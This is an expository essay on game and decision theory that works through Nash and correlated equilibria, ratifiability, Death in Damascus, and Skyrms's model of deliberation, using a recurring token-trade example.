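The players may also follow different chains. Red gives, expecting green to give, while green keeps, expecting red to keep. Red gets nothing and green gets $150. Neither has reasoned badly, and each may be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this in turn, and so on. But each is wrong about which chain the other is following. Common belief in rationality doesn't require the players to be right about each other's choices so, as Pearce notes, a combination of rationalizable options need not be a Nash equilibrium, in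 which each choice is a best reply to the other.

Both parties also survive elimination for Ann and Bob, although they both prefer party A. The problem gets worse with more options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Liz and Robert have lost each other in a four-floor department store and want only to end up on the same floor. All four floors survive elimination for each of them, and they fail to meet in twelve of the sixteen possible outcomes. The example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that such a couple would probably find each other, because each would look for a place so obvious that both would be sure it was obvious to both. If Liz and Robert both love cappuccino, they go to the coffee bar. That is a good reason to choose a floor, but it depends on something they know about each other, which a table of only floors and payoffs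 doesn't include.

Bernheim argues that rationality alone cannot rule out any rationalizable option. If so, the red player needs further information or another assumption about green, because reasoning more carefully from the same premises would not help.

The game of Chicken suggests what the extra assumption might be. Lizzi and Joanna drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or hold her course. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, each gets 0. Holding course is a best reply for a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability at least 2/3, and swerving is a best reply otherwise, so all four outcomes are compatible with common belief in rationality. These include the crash, which happens when each driver is confident that the other will swerve. But the drivers would not keep these beliefs if each knew the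 other's. If Lizzi learned how confident Joanna was, she would expect Joanna to hold her course, and would swerve. Suppose instead that Lizzi is sure that Joanna will swerve, and Joanna is sure that Lizzi won't. Then each could learn what the other believes and still have no reason to change her mind.

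## Finding choices that are best replies to each other

When Lizzi holds her course and Joanna swerves, their choices are best replies to each other. Game theorists stop the regress of forecasts about forecasts by looking for combinations like this one. They start with a complete set of choices, one for each player, and ask whether the players would still make those choices if they all foresaw the whole set.

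*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) states the idea in general form. One list of strategies, with one strategy for each player, "counters" another list if each strategy in it is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second list. A list that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by departing from it alone. In the token trade, the only equilibrium is for both players to keep. An equilibrium never includes an option removed by eliminating strictly dominated options, whether in the first round or a later one.

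A causal decision maker can take the missing number p from the other player's part of an equilibrium. Soares probably has this modification in mind, and it does not change step 4.

### The best-reply map

In the $150 token trade, let r be the probability that red gives and p the probability that green gives. Red's best reply changes when p crosses 2/3, and green's changes when r does. The table shows the best replies for every combination of p and r.

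| | p below 2/3 | p exactly 2/3 | p above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 2/3 | both keep | red does either, green keeps | red gives, green keeps |
| r exactly 2/3 | red keeps, green does either | both do either | red gives, green does either |
| r above 2/3 | red keeps, green gives | red does either, green gives | both give |

An equilibrium is a point that is among its own best replies. In the top left cell, the best reply is r = 0 and p = 0, which lies in that cell, so both players keeping is an equilibrium. Both giving is another, in the bottom right cell. The top right cell contains no equilibrium, because red's best reply there is to give and green's is to keep, which puts the reply in the opposite corner of the table. The other cells on the edges contain no equilibrium either, but the middle cell contains a third, in which each player gives with probability 2/3.

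| Equilibrium | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Both give | $200 |
| Each gives with probability 2/3 | $133 |
| Both keep | $100 |

### Matching pennies

Some games have no equilibrium in definite choices. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob pays Ann $1 if the coins match, and Ann pays Bob $1 if they don't. If both show heads, Bob would rather show tails. If he switches, Ann would rather show tails too, then Bob would rather show heads, and then Ann would as well, which returns them to both showing heads.

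Mixed strategies stop the cycle. If Bob shows heads with probability h, Ann expects 2h − 1 dollars from heads and 1 − 2h from tails, so she is indifferent only when h is ½. Bob is likewise indifferent only when Ann shows heads with probability ½. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability ½ and has an expected payoff of zero. Ann's probabilities depend on Bob's payoffs because they have to make *him* indifferent between heads and tails.

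The same method solves the fugitive's problem at the three bridges. Suppose the risks from the rocks and the cobras are still 10% and 20%. Suppose also that the pursuer always kills a fugitive at the guarded bridge, and is just as satisfied if the rocks or cobras kill the fugitive at another bridge. The equilibrium is then as follows.

| Bridge | Fugitive crosses here | Pursuer waits here |
|---|---|---|
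| Safe | 30% | 40% |
| Rocks | 33% | 34% |
| Cobras | 37% | 26% |

The fugitive survives about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. The fugitive is most likely to choose the bridge with the cobras, because the pursuer has the least reason to guard a bridge that is already dangerous.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium once the players can use mixed strategies. His proof relies on a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani about maps that send each point of a region to a set of points in the same region. If the map meets certain conditions, at least one point lies in the set to which the map sends it. This is a fixed point, and a fixed point of the best-reply map is an equilibrium. In a 2-by-2 game, the conditions hold for these reasons:

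1. The region must be bounded, include its own edges, and contain the straight line between any two of its points. The pairs (r, p) fill a square, which qualifies. Without mixed strategies the players have only its four corners, which don't.
2. Every point must have at least one best reply. It does, because one of a player's two options always pays at least as much as the other.
3. The set of best replies to a point must also contain the line between any two of its members. If giving and keeping tie for best, so does every mixture of them.
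4. The map must have a closed graph. That is, if a series of points approaches a limit and their best replies approach a limit too, the second limit must be a best reply to the first. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so a reply that is best all the way to the limit can't suddenly be worse there.

The result is easy to picture in a symmetric game. In the $150 token trade, the graph of red's best reply against p runs along the bottom of a square until p is 2/3, then vertically to the top, then along the top to the right-hand edge. The third and fourth conditions guarantee the vertical piece, so the line has no break. An unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the reply equals the forecast. This line meets it at 0, 2/3 and 1. In Lizzi and Joanna's game of Chicken, the line starts at the top and drops to the bottom,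 so it crosses the diagonal only once, where each driver swerves with probability 2/3.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, replaced this proof with one based on a rule for adjusting strategies. Each player compares every option with the average payoff of their current mixture, adds weight to the options that beat it, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose both players in the $150 token trade start at one half. Keeping is worth $125, giving $100, and the mixture $112.50. If payoffs are measured in hundreds of dollars, keeping gains 0.125 of weight, and rescaling lowers the probability of giving from 0.5 to 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44. The rule is continuous, so an older theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer implies that it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged. At least one option in any mixture does no better than the average and so gains no weight. If its share doesn't fall after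 rescaling, no other option has gained weight either, so nothing beats the current mixture. Nash used the same rule to show that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries, so that players in identical positions use the same strategy.

Neither proof gives a player a reason to do their part. Aumann (1987) remarked in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that each player should do their part only if the other will. He wrote that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument".

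### What the players have to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) describes what players need to know to be in equilibrium. It begins with an easy case, in which every player is rational and knows what the others will choose. Each choice is then a best reply to the rest, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are rational.

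The harder case is one in which the players remain uncertain. A player's conjecture is the probability distribution that the player assigns to the others' choices. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know three things:

- the payoffs of both players
- that both are rational
- what both conjectures are

To prove this, suppose red gives positive probability to green keeping. Red knows green's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that green is rational, so keeping must be a best reply to green's conjecture. The same holds for every option that either player thinks the other might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other conjecture, as an equilibrium requires.

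This is mutual knowledge, which is much weaker than common knowledge. Red must know what green believes, but green doesn't have to know that red knows it. Mutual knowledge still rules out the mishap in which red gives and green keeps, each expecting the other to do the same. If red knew that green expected red to keep, red could not expect a rational green to give.

In games with three or more players, two players may disagree about what a third will do, and then no single probability distribution can serve as the third player's strategy. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore add two requirements for these games. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutually known.

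Agreement about each individual player isn't enough, as one of their examples shows. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and a third player, Matt, can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays 3 if their coins match and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should decline it. Suppose instead that Matt thinks the chance of a match is 3/4, though he still thinks each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. The players are all rational and agree about the chances for each coin, and all this can be common knowledge, yet their beliefs don't form an equilibrium. They lack a common prior, because Rowena and Colin each put the chance of a match at one half and no difference in information explains Matt's higher figure.

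The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the widespread view that a Nash equilibrium is simply what common knowledge of rationality leads to. Such knowledge isn't sufficient for equilibrium, because it allows every rationalizable outcome, including the mishap with red and green. It isn't necessary either. Suppose red and green both keep, and each is certain that the other will. Each also thinks it as likely as not that the other expects to receive a token and is keeping by mistake. Each has still chosen the best reply to what the other does, so they are in equilibrium even though neither believes the other is rational.

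That counterexample requires the players to know each other's choices. For players who know only each other's conjectures, Polak (1997) shows in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* that Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions do imply common knowledge of rationality in games of complete information. In these games, the payoffs are common knowledge. But the conditions are not necessary for equilibrium, which players can also reach by accident.

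### Mixed strategies as other people's beliefs

A player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason of their own to randomize, because every option in the mixture has the same expected payoff. Aumann notes that the only purpose of randomizing is to keep the others from changing their strategies, and he doubts that serious people base important decisions on a coin toss. The need for secrecy may justify randomizing in matching pennies, but in the $150 token trade a player who means to give would like the other to know it.

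Aumann and Brandenburger therefore treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture, so 2/3 is red's confidence that green will give. The equilibrium then consists of beliefs and no longer guarantees that the players' acts are best replies to each other. At 2/3, either choice is a best reply to the belief, so red may give while green keeps, in which case red gets nothing.

Harsanyi had shown in 1973 how such beliefs could arise. Suppose each player has a private mood that makes giving worth up to $1 more or less than the table shows, with every value in that range equally likely. A player gives if the mood is worth more than 100 − 150p dollars. In one equilibrium, each player gives unless the mood is worth less than about −34 cents, which makes p about 0.669. Neither player randomizes, and a player is almost never indifferent, but an observer who can't see the moods should assign nearly the same probabilities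 as in the mixed equilibrium. As the range of moods shrinks toward zero, p approaches 2/3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, in which the probabilities are shares of a large population, so that two-thirds of the people who might be playing green are givers. On any of these readings, 2/3 is a poor prediction for the $150 token trade. If p is slightly above 2/3, red should give for certain, and if it is slightly below, red should keep. The prediction also moves in the wrong direction when the fee for cashing two tokens rises from $150 to $200. The probability of giving in the mixed equilibrium falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though keeping has become less attractive.

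### Letting choices depend on a signal

Players whose choices depend on related pieces of information can sometimes do better than in any Nash equilibrium. Aumann's version of Chicken has these payoffs:

| | Joanna swerves | Joanna holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lizzi swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Lizzi holds | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 4⅔. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only her own part. A driver who hears "hold" knows that the other heard "swerve", so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so she expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from holding. Neither gains by disobeying, and each expects 5. Choosing randomly among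 the Nash equilibria couldn't give them both 5, because no Nash equilibrium gives the pair a total above 9⅓.

Aumann calls such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. No mediator is needed, because any information the players already have can serve the same purpose. His main theorem is that if the players have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes expected utility given their own information, then the probabilities of the outcomes form a correlated equilibrium. Aumann also uses this result to answer Kadane and Larkey, arguing that equilibrium follows from the use of subjective probabilities once the players reason about each other.

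A driver who hears the signal "swerve" learns something about what the other driver will do, though her swerving doesn't influence it. Aumann explains that a player's evidence about the others is the information that led to her choice, not the choice itself. So a causal decision maker can use the signal like any other evidence.

This theorem depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann defends that assumption by arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He shows that without it, two rational players in a zero-sum game can each expect to win 3. Almost any outcome is then possible, much as with rationalizability.

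### Several equilibria and no rule for choosing

Finding all three equilibria in the $150 token trade doesn't tell a player which option to choose. The equilibrium where both give is payoff dominant, meaning that both players prefer it to the other two. The equilibrium where both keep is risk dominant, meaning roughly that it is safer for a player who is unsure which equilibrium the other expects. A player who departs alone from both giving loses $50, while one who departs alone from both keeping loses $100. In a symmetric 2-by-2 game, the equilibrium with the larger loss is risk dominant, and its option is the best reply when the other player is equally likely to choose either option. Giving would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant only if the fee were above $200.

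Neither criterion follows from the players' rationality. Red should give if p is above 2/3, but the higher payoff from both giving is a reason to think p is that high only if green finds it persuasive too. Green has the same problem in predicting red. Talking beforehand may not help, because green does better when red gives, whether green plans to give ($200 instead of nothing) or keep ($150 instead of $100). Green would promise to give either way, so red learns little from the promise.

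In the department store, Liz and Robert are in equilibrium if they both go to the same floor, whichever of the four it is. The regress returns when they have to choose among these equilibria, because neither has a reason to pick a floor without some confidence that the other will pick it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common knowledge that they will both go to a particular floor would be enough to give each a reason to go there. David Lewis built his account of convention on this idea.

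Nash called a game solvable only if the players can pick their parts from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium. Games in which one player's gain is the other's loss always meet this condition. The $150 token trade does not, because if red plays its part of one equilibrium and green plays its part of another, red can end up with nothing.

### Where correct beliefs come from

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, the players need some way to know each other's conjectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that such knowledge conflicts with the idea of a simultaneous game, in which nobody sees what the others are doing. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of it. The example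 works because the salesman has met many similar customers, and two strangers in a new game have no such record.

The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* finds justifications of this kind for Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether players could reach a common prior by themselves if they know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will prove correct. He concludes that these two assumptions contradict each other in general, but are consistent in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

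Those games are also the ones in which a player can rely on equilibrium without knowing what the opponent believes. Ann's half-and-half mixture has an expected payoff of zero even if Bob knows she is using it, and the fugitive's mixture gives the same 60% chance of survival against any pursuer. However, Ann forgoes a profit if Bob tends to show heads. The $150 token trade offers no such protection. A player who gives with probability 2/3 expects only $33 against an opponent who keeps.

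### How hard an equilibrium is to find

One can prove that an equilibrium exists without knowing how to find one. In a two-player game, one could guess which options each player uses and solve for the probabilities that make those options equally good. With ten options each, there are about a million pairs of guesses to check, and with fifty there are more than 10³⁰.

Computer scientists have strong reasons to doubt that any method is fast for all games. Problems in the class PPAD must have solutions, by arguments such as the fixed-point theorem, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding them in general. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) recounts that computing even an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for doing this would solve every problem in the class efficiently. In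 an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by switching.

With three players, the probabilities in an exact equilibrium can be impossible to write as fractions. In a simple three-player poker game with only high and low cards, Nash found that the first player should open on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 31%. Computing exact equilibria of three-player games is complete for a further class called FIXP, according to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026).

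Restricting the search to definite choices doesn't make it easy either. The players could take turns switching to their best replies until nobody wants to switch. In matching pennies this process never ends, and *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) cites results showing that it can take exponentially many steps even in games where it is sure to stop.

Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute. As Aumann points out, linear inequalities define them, one for each instruction and each way of disobeying it. A game between two players with fifty options each has 4,900 such inequalities in 2,500 unknown probabilities, which a computer can solve with standard methods. But the players need a source of signals and have to agree on which of the many correlated equilibria to use.

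These results describe the worst cases, and a small table like the $150 token trade can be solved by hand in a minute. In a large game, though, an equilibrium can be hard to find, which also makes it a less reliable forecast of what the other player will do. Suppose red finds the only equilibrium after a week of computing. Red should play its part only if green has probably found the equilibrium too, or has arrived at green's part some other way.

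## Revising one's forecast while deciding

Finding an equilibrium means looking at both players' choices at once. Causal decision theorists have also tried to reach one from the position of a single agent who is still deciding. This agent can notice which option they are leaning towards, and if the other player is a good predictor, that leaning is evidence about what the other player will do. The beliefs used in step 4 of the plain causal procedure can therefore change while the agent is following it, which can change the best option.

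### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published it in 1978 alongside one of the first versions of causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

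Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes the details that make this a decision problem. The man knows that Death works from an appointment book, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in. Death filled in the book weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. The man can't change the entry now, so a causal decision maker holds it fixed. But once he decides on a city, he should expect the book to name it.

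Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, sets the utility of meeting Death at −100 and of a reprieve at 0. If the man trusts the predictions completely, his probability that the book names Damascus equals his probability *s* of staying there. Staying is then worth −100*s* to him, and leaving is worth −100(1 − *s*).

| Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
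|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −90 |
| 0.4 | −40 | −60 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.6 | −60 | −40 |
| 0.9 | −90 | −10 |

The more he leans towards a city, the worse it looks, so favouring either staying or leaving makes the other the better option. He has a reason to change his leaning unless *s* is ½.

An evidential decision maker doesn't have this trouble. Each city is equally bad news, and a small advantage settles the matter. If the man's mother lives in Damascus and seeing her is worth 5, staying scores −95 and leaving −100. For the causal decision maker, the visit only moves the balance point. Staying is now worth 5 − 100*s* and leaving −100 + 100*s*, which are equal when *s* is 0.525. (Harper puts the balance point at ½ in this version too. That is the man's part of the equilibrium if Death chooses a best reply to the man's strategy. But a man whose forecast simply follows his own leaning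 would value staying at −45 and leaving at −50 when *s* is ½, so he would lean a little further towards staying.)

### Options that survive being chosen

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed a test that choosing either city fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision is ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected payoff under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey hoped the test would make evidential decision theory agree with the causal theory, but later conceded that it doesn't always.

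Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an exact version, which extends Lewis's formula. The expected utility of an act B, on the supposition that one will do A, is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × U(K and B).

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. To compare these utilities, the agent supposes that they will do A, updates their beliefs about K, the factors outside their influence, and holds those beliefs fixed while comparing A with the alternatives. If the man supposes that he will stay in Damascus, staying is worth −100 and leaving is worth 0, so staying is not ratifiable. Leaving is not ratifiable either, by the same reasoning.

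Harper's solution is for the man to toss a coin. Suppose Death can predict that the man will toss it but not how it will land. Given that he tosses it, the man has no idea which city is in the book, and every option is worth −50. Tossing the coin is then ratifiable, and it gives him an even chance of survival.

Harper recommends choosing, from the ratifiable options, the one with the highest expected utility by one's present beliefs, and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation if no option is ratifiable. Following this rule can mean passing over the option that currently looks best, which can seem perverse. In an example from Skyrms, an agent can take whatever is under one of three shells. If a very good predictor predicted the first shell, it put 10 cents there and nothing under the others. If it predicted the second, it put $10 there and $100 under the third. If it predicted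 the third, it put $20 there and $200 under the second. Of the three definite choices, only the first is ratifiable, and it pays 10 cents.

Mixed strategies solve this problem, but only if the agent can randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. Suppose the agent chooses the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, and expects the predictor to have predicted each shell with those same probabilities. Both shells are then worth about $73, so the mixture is also ratifiable, and far better.

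### From ratifiability to equilibrium

In a game, the other player takes the place of Death's appointment book. Harper's argument that ratifiability leads to equilibrium, which he develops further in a later paper, has three steps:

1. Red supposes that some strategy X is red's part of the rational solution to the game.
2. Green can reason as well as red can, so green will work this out and choose a best reply to X.
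3. Red checks whether X is a best reply to what green would then do, and rejects X if it is not.

If X passes, red's strategy and green's are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. In the token trade, keeping passes the test, but giving fails because green's best reply is to keep, which leaves red with nothing.

The supposition in step 1 doesn't give red any power over green. Harper brings this out with the following game.

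| | Green: Left | Green: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Red: Top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Red: Bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Red is sure that green will choose a best reply, so Top is evidence that red will get 3, and Bottom is evidence that red will get 2. An evidential decision maker therefore chooses Top. To test whether Top is ratifiable, red uses the link between the two choices to form a belief about green, then holds that belief fixed while comparing options. If red chooses Top and green chooses Left, red would get 10 by choosing Bottom instead, so Top is not ratifiable. It is also strictly dominated.

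The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Joyce and Allan Gibbard on the role of ratification in games, and works through matching pennies. Each player predicts the other well and knows that the other does too. A player who decides on heads or tails therefore has reason to expect the other player to choose the side that beats it. Tossing the coin is ratifiable for both players, and the game's Nash equilibrium is for both to toss.

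Skyrms reaches equilibrium without assuming that one player can work out the other's choice. Suppose red will receive some information and then choose the option with the highest expected payoff, and already knows which option each possible piece of information would lead to. Skyrms proves that red can be certain now of choosing a ratifiable option. Giving is best in light of each piece of information that would lead red to give, so it is best on the supposition that one of those pieces arrives, which is the same as the supposition that red gives. The information may come from thinking alone. If all the players are in this position and start with the same probabilities, they are in Aumann's correlated equilibrium. If they also already know what they will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

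People can't always know in advance both that they will choose the option that is best by their final beliefs and which option each line of thought would lead them to. The man in Death in Damascus can't know both if he has no coin to toss, because none of his options is then ratifiable.

In the $150 token trade, giving, keeping and giving with probability 2/3 are all ratifiable by Harper's test, so the test doesn't settle which to choose. Gallow and David Barnett have each proposed comparing how much each option would beat the alternative on the supposition that one chooses it. If red expects green to match, giving wins by $50 and keeping by $100, so by this measure red should keep. The same two figures make keeping risk dominant.

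### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Ratifiability applies to the end of deliberation. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms models how a player gets there. At each moment, the player has a probability for each of their own options, and Skyrms calls these probabilities together a state of indecision. The player calculates the expected payoff of every option, shifts some probability towards those with a higher expected payoff than the current mixture, and repeats the calculation with the new probabilities.

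One version adapts the rule that Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. An option's gain is the amount, if positive, by which its expected payoff exceeds that of the current mixture. If p is the probability of giving, the next value is

p′ = (k × p + gain from giving) / (k + total gain).

Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, explains that k is an "index of caution", so a player with a higher k moves more slowly. A player who knows that further thought may change the expected payoffs has no reason to jump straight to the option that looks best now.

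Suppose that k is 100, with payoffs in dollars, and that both players in the $150 token trade start with a probability of 0.8 of giving. Giving is worth $160, keeping $140 and the current mixture $156. Giving therefore has a gain of 4 and keeping has none, so the next probability of giving is (80 + 4)/104, or about 0.808. If both players start at 0.5, the first step lowers the probability to about 0.444, as already worked out for Nash's rule.

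| Steps taken | Probability of giving, from 0.8 | Probability of giving, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.866 | 0.131 |

The first pair of players are moving towards both giving, and the second pair towards both keeping. The dividing line is 2/3, where the two options are equally good. Players who start exactly there stay there, but any deviation, however small, leads them towards one of the other equilibria. In the original token trade, the players approach keeping from any starting point.

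In Death in Damascus, by contrast, a man who moves away from the balance point revises back toward it. With k at 100, his probability of staying goes from 0.6 to 0.536 and then 0.516. With k at 10, he overshoots, and the probability goes from 0.6 to 0.27, then 0.83, then 0.13. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always brings him to the balance point, and that adjustment in separate steps will do so if it becomes more cautious over time.

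### What the players must know about each other's deliberation

So far, both players have had the same starting point. More generally, each player begins in a state of indecision and updates a forecast of what the other will do by what Skyrms calls emulation. After each step, red repeats green's calculation to find green's new state of indecision, and uses that as the new forecast.

Pacuit runs the rule on a game in which Ann and Bob want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet at Ann's favourite, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If they meet at Bob's, the payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get nothing. Ann starts with a 0.2 probability of going to her favourite, and Bob starts with a 0.4 probability of going there. With k at 10, Ann first moves slightly towards her favourite, because at Bob's current probabilities it is worth 0.8 to her and his is worth 0.6. But Bob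 is moving steadily towards his favourite. After four steps, his probability of going to hers is below 1/3, which makes his favourite worth more to her, and she starts moving towards it too.

Skyrms's main result about games requires these things to be common knowledge:

- each player's initial probabilities
- that each player updates by emulation
- that each player's rule "seeks the good", meaning that it raises an option's probability only if the option beats the current mixture, and raises the combined probability of all the options that do

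Under these conditions, the players' deliberations come to rest exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. This is because, as in Nash's proof, a player stops revising only when no option is better than the current mixture. All rules that seek the good have the same resting points, although different rules may lead players to different ones.

The result depends on assumptions about the start of deliberation that are as demanding as those Aumann and Brandenburger made about its end. Two strangers in the $150 token trade have no obvious way to know that both are starting at 0.8. The players may also have an unfortunate starting point, as *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) shows using a game with the following payoffs.

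| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First player: Up | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| First player: Down | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

If every option starts out equally likely, Safe is worth 1 to the first player, while Up and Down are worth ½ each. The first player raises the probability of Safe and divides the rest equally between Up and Down. This keeps Left and Right equally good for the second player, whose probabilities never change. Deliberation ends with the first player choosing Safe and getting 1. Harper argues that rational players would reach Up and Left, which pays the first player 3 and leaves the second no worse off. They could do so if they started with Up more likely than Down. They have a reason to start that way, because a mixture of Safe and Up strictly dominates Down. Eliminating dominated options before deliberating would help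 them.

Emulation also differs from the reasoning in Death in Damascus, where the man learns about the book by treating his own leaning as evidence. Harper checked whether the two could be the same process. If they were, a player's forecasts at successive steps should fit a fixed pair of conditional probabilities, one for each of the player's own options. In one of Harper's examples, that would require an impossible probability of 1.2. Red's forecast of green changes because red has calculated green's next step. This is ordinary prediction, and a causal decision maker can use it without believing that the two choices are linked.

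### Can deliberators predict their own choices?

Skyrms's rule requires red to assign a probability to giving while still deciding whether to give. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberators cannot assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between, because deliberation "crowds out prediction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi rejected both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory for allowing such probabilities.

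Bets show why one might agree with Levi. A standard way to measure someone's probability for an event is to see what bets on it they would accept. But suppose that in the $150 token trade, someone offers red a ticket that pays $100 if red keeps. With the ticket, keeping becomes strictly dominant, so red's willingness to buy it is little evidence of how likely red was to keep before the offer.

Joyce replied that this is a problem with the measuring instrument, much as a warm thermometer can heat the liquid it measures. People can have degrees of belief about their own acts even if bets are a poor way to measure them. Joyce added that causal decision theory doesn't need these probabilities anyway. That is true of the plain causal procedure, which uses only red's beliefs about green, but not of Skyrms's rule as he states it. Someone who agrees with Levi can still use much of the model by reading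 the 0.8 as green's probability that red will give, as Aumann and Brandenburger read mixed strategies. Red can then work out how green's forecast will develop without predicting red's own choice.

### Whether deliberation has to come to rest

Suppose the man in Damascus deliberates until the two cities seem equally good to him, then leaves for Aleppo. On the road, he has strong evidence that Death is waiting there. He will wish he had stayed in Damascus, and he could have foreseen this.

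Frank Arntzenius and Joyce agree that the tie is the right position from which to assess the man's options. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at such a balance point and acts from it by performing a mixed act. Joyce argues that people should use all the free information that bears on a choice before making it, and that the man keeps gaining information until he reaches the tie. He can then pick either city. Unlike Joyce, Arntzenius counts the man's regret against the rationality of the choice. Joyce seems right about this case, because the man would have the same regret in either city, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one.

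Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither requirement. A causal decision maker should always use their current beliefs, and if those beliefs change during deliberation, so does the best option. Armendt applies this to a well-known objection by Andy Egan, in which Mary is considering shooting her rival, Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and thinks she would probably hit, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. If she puts the chance of hitting at 0.8, shooting is worth 6. Egan concludes that causal decision theory wrongly tells her to shoot.

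Armendt replies that the advice was right only for the beliefs Mary began with. As she leans towards shooting, she gains evidence that she has the lesion. If her estimated chance of hitting falls to 0.3, shooting is worth −4, and under the plain causal procedure she should not shoot. But leaning against shooting is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. On this account, Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation.

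The accounts differ in practice when deliberation takes significant time or effort. Taken literally, Arntzenius's and Joyce's accounts say that Mary should not act before she reaches the tie. Armendt says that she may stop earlier and act on the beliefs she then has, and Joyce would accept this if deliberating further took enough time or effort. Armendt suggests that anyone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie should just pick an option. This is sensible advice in Damascus, where the man cannot do better by thinking longer, but poor advice in the $150 token trade, where a tie at 2/3 is worth only $133 and any further evidence about green would break it.

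### When evidential reasoners reach the causal answer

Deliberation also bears on the dispute between the causal and evidential theories. In the token trade, let x be the probability that green gives if red gives, and y the probability that green gives if red keeps. Under evidential reasoning, giving is worth 200x to red and keeping is worth 100 + 200y, so giving is better if x exceeds y by more than ½. A causal decision maker keeps the token regardless of x and y.

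Jeffrey and Ellery Eells argued that the gap between x and y disappears for a reflective player. Red's choice is evidence about green only because it is a sign of how red thinks. If red already knows their own beliefs and desires, the choice gives red no further evidence about green, so even an evidential reasoner should keep.

Skyrms found that this doesn't follow once the player's deliberation is spelled out. In the model, the gap closes only as red becomes nearly certain of what to do. Suppose red begins undecided, with a wide gap, and so leans towards giving. As red becomes more confident of giving, the gap narrows, and when the gap reaches ½ the two options tie. Red stops there, probably about to give but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Skyrms's example was Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as the token trade but involves larger sums of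 money.

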